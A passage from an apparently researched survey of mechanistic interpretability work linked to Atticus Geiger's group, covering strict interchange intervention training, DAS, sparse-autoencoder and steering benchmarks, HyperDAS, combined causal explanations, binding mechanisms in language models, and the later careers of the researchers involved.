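Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three units. The assigned unit holds 3x + 2, and the other two hold x and −x. For x = 1 the answer is 5. Swapping in the assigned unit's value from x = 4 gives 14, as it should. But swapping in only the second unit's value from x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, though that unit should be irrelevant. Ordinary interchange intervention training would not detect this.

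Gupta and colleagues' version, strict interchange intervention training, also swaps the unassigned parts and penalizes the network if the answer changes. They used it to build 86 small transformers, 85 based on short programs and one on a simplified account of how GPT-2 completes the sentences about Mary and John. An existing tool, Tracr, can compile such programs into transformers, but most of the resulting weights are zero. The strictly trained networks had weights much closer to those of ordinary networks.

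Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 main models they evaluated until it scored 100% on held-out data for both kinds of swap. With the ordinary method, unassigned parts often affected the output. With the strict method, these parts had little effect when the researchers swapped them or replaced them with average values, but setting them to zero changed some outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the intended algorithms are not entirely accurate descriptions of the networks, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

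They then compared five automated methods for finding which parts of a network perform a task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison had found them about equal. ACDC did not differ significantly from an improved version of edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes. The basic version of edge attribution patching did poorly. Gradients were unusually small in these networks, possibly because of the training to 100%, so some methods may have done badly for a reason that wouldn't apply to ordinary models.

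InterpBench can't settle the dispute over DAS because each network performs only one small task, and strict training controls whole attention heads and MLPs, not directions within them. Signals could therefore still cancel out inside a single component. Gupta and colleagues suggest training on directions next, which would allow a test of DAS. Their main idea has remained useful, and the Causal Abstraction Error, which Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2026, relies on the same step.

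Gupta and Iván Arcuschin, a co-author of InterpBench, later worked with Geiger on a larger benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares interpretability methods across four tasks and five models. In its tests, DAS generally did best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoders mostly did no better than a model's ordinary dimensions. This supports DAS as a practical tool, but it is not an independent assessment, because Geiger helped to invent DAS and to lead the benchmark.

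Geiger also co-authored the review by Sharkey and colleagues with Nanda and Garriga-Alonso, the two MATS mentors behind these projects. As in Joseph Miller's case, this is not evidence that Geiger supervised any of their scholars.

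## Experiments by the group's junior researchers, and their later careers

Geiger also worked with junior researchers in his own group and at several universities. Their experiments address practical questions in applying causal abstraction, such as which features to swap, where in the text to swap them, and what to do when an explanation works only some of the time. None of these researchers has a documented link to MATS.

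### Separating a city's country from its continent

By 2024 interpretability researchers were training ever larger sparse autoencoders, but few had checked whether the features were useful in causal experiments. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether they could use these features to change the country GPT-2 Small assigns to a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. For example, swapping the country features from Tokyo into a prompt about Toronto should make the model output Japan as Toronto's country but still output North America as its continent.

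They kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model already knew, which left 40. Pairing every city with every city, once for each attribute, gave 3,200 swaps, of which they held out 20% for testing. They compared four public autoencoders with the model's ordinary neurons and with DAS. For each, they trained a mask of on/off switches to select which features to swap. DAS learned its directions from the same task, so they treated it as an upper limit.

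The table shows the results when they targeted the country. The average combines the accuracy for changing the country with the accuracy for keeping the continent.

| Features swapped | Country correct, layer 1 | Continent correct, layer 1 | Average, layer 1 | Average, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 95% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
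| Apollo autoencoder, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% | 44% |
| Apollo autoencoder, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% | 44% |
| Bloom autoencoder | 49% | 36% | 43% | 64% |

The best autoencoder only matched the neurons, which probably did little to separate country from continent. When the target was the country, the mask in layer 1 swapped 89% of the neurons, which would nearly always change the country but would keep the continent only if the two cities shared one. When the target was the continent, the mask swapped just 12%. The country then stayed correct 97% of the time, but the continent was correct only 48% of the time, about what would be expected if the swap had done nothing.

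Autoencoders also lose information when they rebuild a model's activations. Even without a swap, GPT-2 Small kept 95% of its country knowledge in layer 1 with the OpenAI autoencoder, 56% with Bloom's and 1% with the second Apollo version. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 86% in the table, so one of the two may be wrong.

The DAS result suggests that the model has separate directions for the two facts, which the autoencoders missed. But the same 40 cities appeared in training and testing, and each activation vector has 768 dimensions, so DAS may have partly learned the individual cities. This was a small test of early autoencoders on an old model.

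### AxBench and the argument over steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Geiger co-authored, was a much larger comparison. It tested steering, which means pushing a model's output toward a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The tests used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

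Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615, and the team's new steering method scored 0.543. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, lower even than steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which scored 0.239.

The autoencoders may have done badly partly because of their labels. The team took its concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. When the team instead used labeled examples to choose a feature for each concept, the autoencoders' score for detecting concepts rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But steering didn't improve (0.157), so a feature that detects a concept well may still be bad at producing it.

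In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to autoencoders. They matched features to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and layer. On several forums, steering with these features came close to LoRA's AxBench score but remained below prompting's.

They acknowledge that this is a partial rebuttal. Prompting also scored higher with their labels, so the concepts were probably easier, and they took LoRA's score from the original concepts. They started from features that matched some tag, whereas someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept may find no matching feature. Their result is more encouraging for studying models than for controlling them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and doubt that it is useful in production.

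### Learning where to intervene

DAS leaves the researcher to choose which token's activations to swap. For a fact about a person or city, researchers usually choose the last token of the name, which isn't always right. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to make the choice. It works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork takes in a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on a base text ("Vienna is in") and a source text ("I love Paris").
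2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token and selects the best matches, here "nna" and "Paris".
3. It computes a vector v and uses it to adjust a shared set of directions, R₀, by the formula R = R₀(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv).
4. It swaps the activations at the chosen tokens along the directions in R. The model should then complete the base text with "France".

The bracketed expression in step 3 is a reflection, which preserves lengths and right angles, so the new directions still work in the DAS swap formula. A single hypernetwork can therefore produce different directions for different concepts.

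Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, the benchmark that also supplied Chaudhary and Geiger's city data. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs, and measures how often a swap changes the intended attribute and leaves the others unchanged. HyperDAS averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for an earlier version of DAS that always used the last token of the name. A single hypernetwork trained on all five categories scored 80.7%. In a test on one attribute, training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training the earlier version.

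A powerful hypernetwork might learn to force the right output without finding where the model stores the attribute. One shortcut was to check whether the base text asked about the target attribute and, if it didn't, leave the activations unchanged. The team blocked this by hiding that part of the text from the hypernetwork. They also penalized it for matching one source token to many base tokens. With no penalty or too large a penalty, it could still score about 94% when allowed to blend tokens, but it failed once each token could be matched to only one other.

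Some doubt remained despite these precautions. In city names of three tokens, the best version usually took information from the last token of the source name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base name. If the model stores a fact in one place, reading and overwriting it should involve the same place. A version that encouraged this symmetry averaged 76.9%. Most of the drop came from verbs, where the score fell from about 96% to 63%. On cities and physical objects, the symmetric version did slightly better than the original and clearly better than the earlier method. The improvement there looks real, but the original version's score on verbs is harder to trust.

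### Explanations that hold for some inputs

An interchange intervention accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret, because the proposed algorithm could be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) suggest describing the network with different algorithms for different inputs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then used DAS to look for partial sums in each layer. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every informative account of the model's computation was only partly accurate. Among the partial sums, the sum of the first two numbers fit best, probably because the model processes text from left to right.

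To combine the accounts, they tested swaps between every pair of inputs. For each algorithm, they collected the inputs on which its swaps succeeded most often, stopping before accuracy fell below a chosen threshold. They picked the algorithm that covered the most inputs, assigned those inputs to it, and repeated the process with the rest. They assigned any leftover inputs to a trivial account, which is always accurate because it doesn't describe the steps between input and output.

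They define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs outside the trivial account. If the trivial account covers 250 of the 1,000 possible sums, the strength is 0.75. Researchers can make an explanation more accurate by giving up some strength, and they give up less if they combine algorithms.

In a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical expressions. When the required accuracy was 100%, individual algorithms in one comparison covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, though each of its parts covered less than half. When the required accuracy was 80%, single algorithms covered all the inputs, so combining them could not increase coverage.

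Some of this gain is automatic, because the procedure selects inputs after seeing which swaps succeed. It also counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same algorithm. It produces a list of inputs but no rule for predicting which algorithm the network will use on a new one.

### How models retrieve paired items

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) build on this approach in *Mixing Mechanisms* but do provide a rule. They studied how a language model identifies who loves pie after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Earlier research suggested that the model finds the clause that mentions pie, here the second, and retrieves the name from that position. They call this the positional mechanism and propose two others. The lexical mechanism looks for the item paired with the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer.

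The model needs the pointer because of the order of the words. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" at the "Tim" token. If the question is who loves tea, the model can't answer by searching for the name stored with "tea". Some earlier step has to find Tim and create a pointer.

To tell the mechanisms apart, they used pairs of texts like these. In the base text, Ann is paired with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe is paired with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They then replaced the base run's activations at the last token with those from the source run.

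| What the swapped activations carry | Answer to the base question |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | tea |
| The position of the answer (second pair) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the swap had copied the answer itself. So they changed the source answer to "cod", which doesn't appear in the base text. When they made the swap at the layer they were studying, the model didn't answer "cod", but when they made it one layer later, it did. This suggests that the earlier layer held a pointer, which failed because it had nothing to point to in the base text.

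In lists of 20 groups of items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model often chose an item from a nearby group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore gave each item i a score that combines the three mechanisms:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centered on i_P whose width depends on i_P. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights also depend on the place selected.

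They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B, using 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of places. It predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The older account, which puts all the probability on the item at i_P, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by treating every item as equally likely.

But the older account is a weak comparison because it allows no uncertainty. A bell curve around the position, with no other mechanism, scored about 0.76 on average, so much of the improvement comes from allowing uncertainty about position, and the rest comes from the other two mechanisms. The 0.95 measures agreement with probabilities averaged over many swaps, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts correctly.

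They found the same three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When they inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the items, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why models often overlook material in the middle of long texts. This is plausible, but lists with filler between the items are quite unlike ordinary documents.

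### Where the researchers came from and where they went

Three of the five papers by Geiger and his colleagues have first authors from the group, two of whom also listed a university affiliation.

| Paper | First author | Affiliation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Maheep Chaudhary | Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | Zhengxuan Wu | Stanford |
| Sun and colleagues | Jiuding Sun | Pr(Ai)²R Group and, apparently, Stanford |
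| Pîslar and colleagues | Theodora-Mara Pîslar | University of Amsterdam |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Yoav Gur-Arieh | Tel Aviv University and Pr(Ai)²R Group |

Chaudhary and Geiger's paper has no acknowledgments. The other four papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy but not MATS. Geiger listed both the group and Goodfire as affiliations in *Mixing Mechanisms*, so he seems to have stayed connected to the group for at least some time after joining Goodfire.

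Chaudhary's career is the best documented. According to his CV, he joined the group when it began in October 2023, while studying for a master's degree in Singapore, and worked under Geiger as an alignment research engineer until September 2024. He then interned at the University of Oxford, took part in the AI Safety Camp research program, and joined the research organization Algoverse as a machine learning engineer in June 2025. His CV lists several short positions but not MATS, so he probably did not attend it.

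Less is recorded about Amir Zur and Sonakshi Chauhan, who were both in the group when they worked on the JMLR paper. Zur studied linguistics and computer science at Stanford, with Potts and Geiger as research advisers. In the group, Zur researched how language models make decisions while generating text, then became a data scientist at Microsoft in August 2024. Chauhan was later first author on a paper with Chaudhary about punctuation in language models. Chaudhary's summary in *Surgically making neural networks safe!* is that models use punctuation as intermediate storage. Tigges, Hollinsworth and their co-authors found something similar at commas in 2023, but the similarity doesn't show that anyone moved between the programs.

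Wu, who was never listed under the group in these papers, finished a Stanford PhD and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Tigges, one of the two MATS scholars from the sentiment study, was at Goodfire by November 2026 but had not joined Geiger's group. There is no record of the other, Hollinsworth, joining either.

There are therefore no documented moves between MATS and the group in either direction. The lack of a record is fairly strong evidence that Chaudhary made no such move, but weaker evidence for Zur, whose page is short and dates from 2024. For Chauhan, Sun and Gur-Arieh, the evidence is mainly what they put in their papers. The group may also have had interns who never published, but the known researchers came mostly through universities, and Zur already knew Geiger from Stanford.

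These are too few careers to show what effect either program had. Zur might have gone to Microsoft without the group, and Tigges to Goodfire without MATS.
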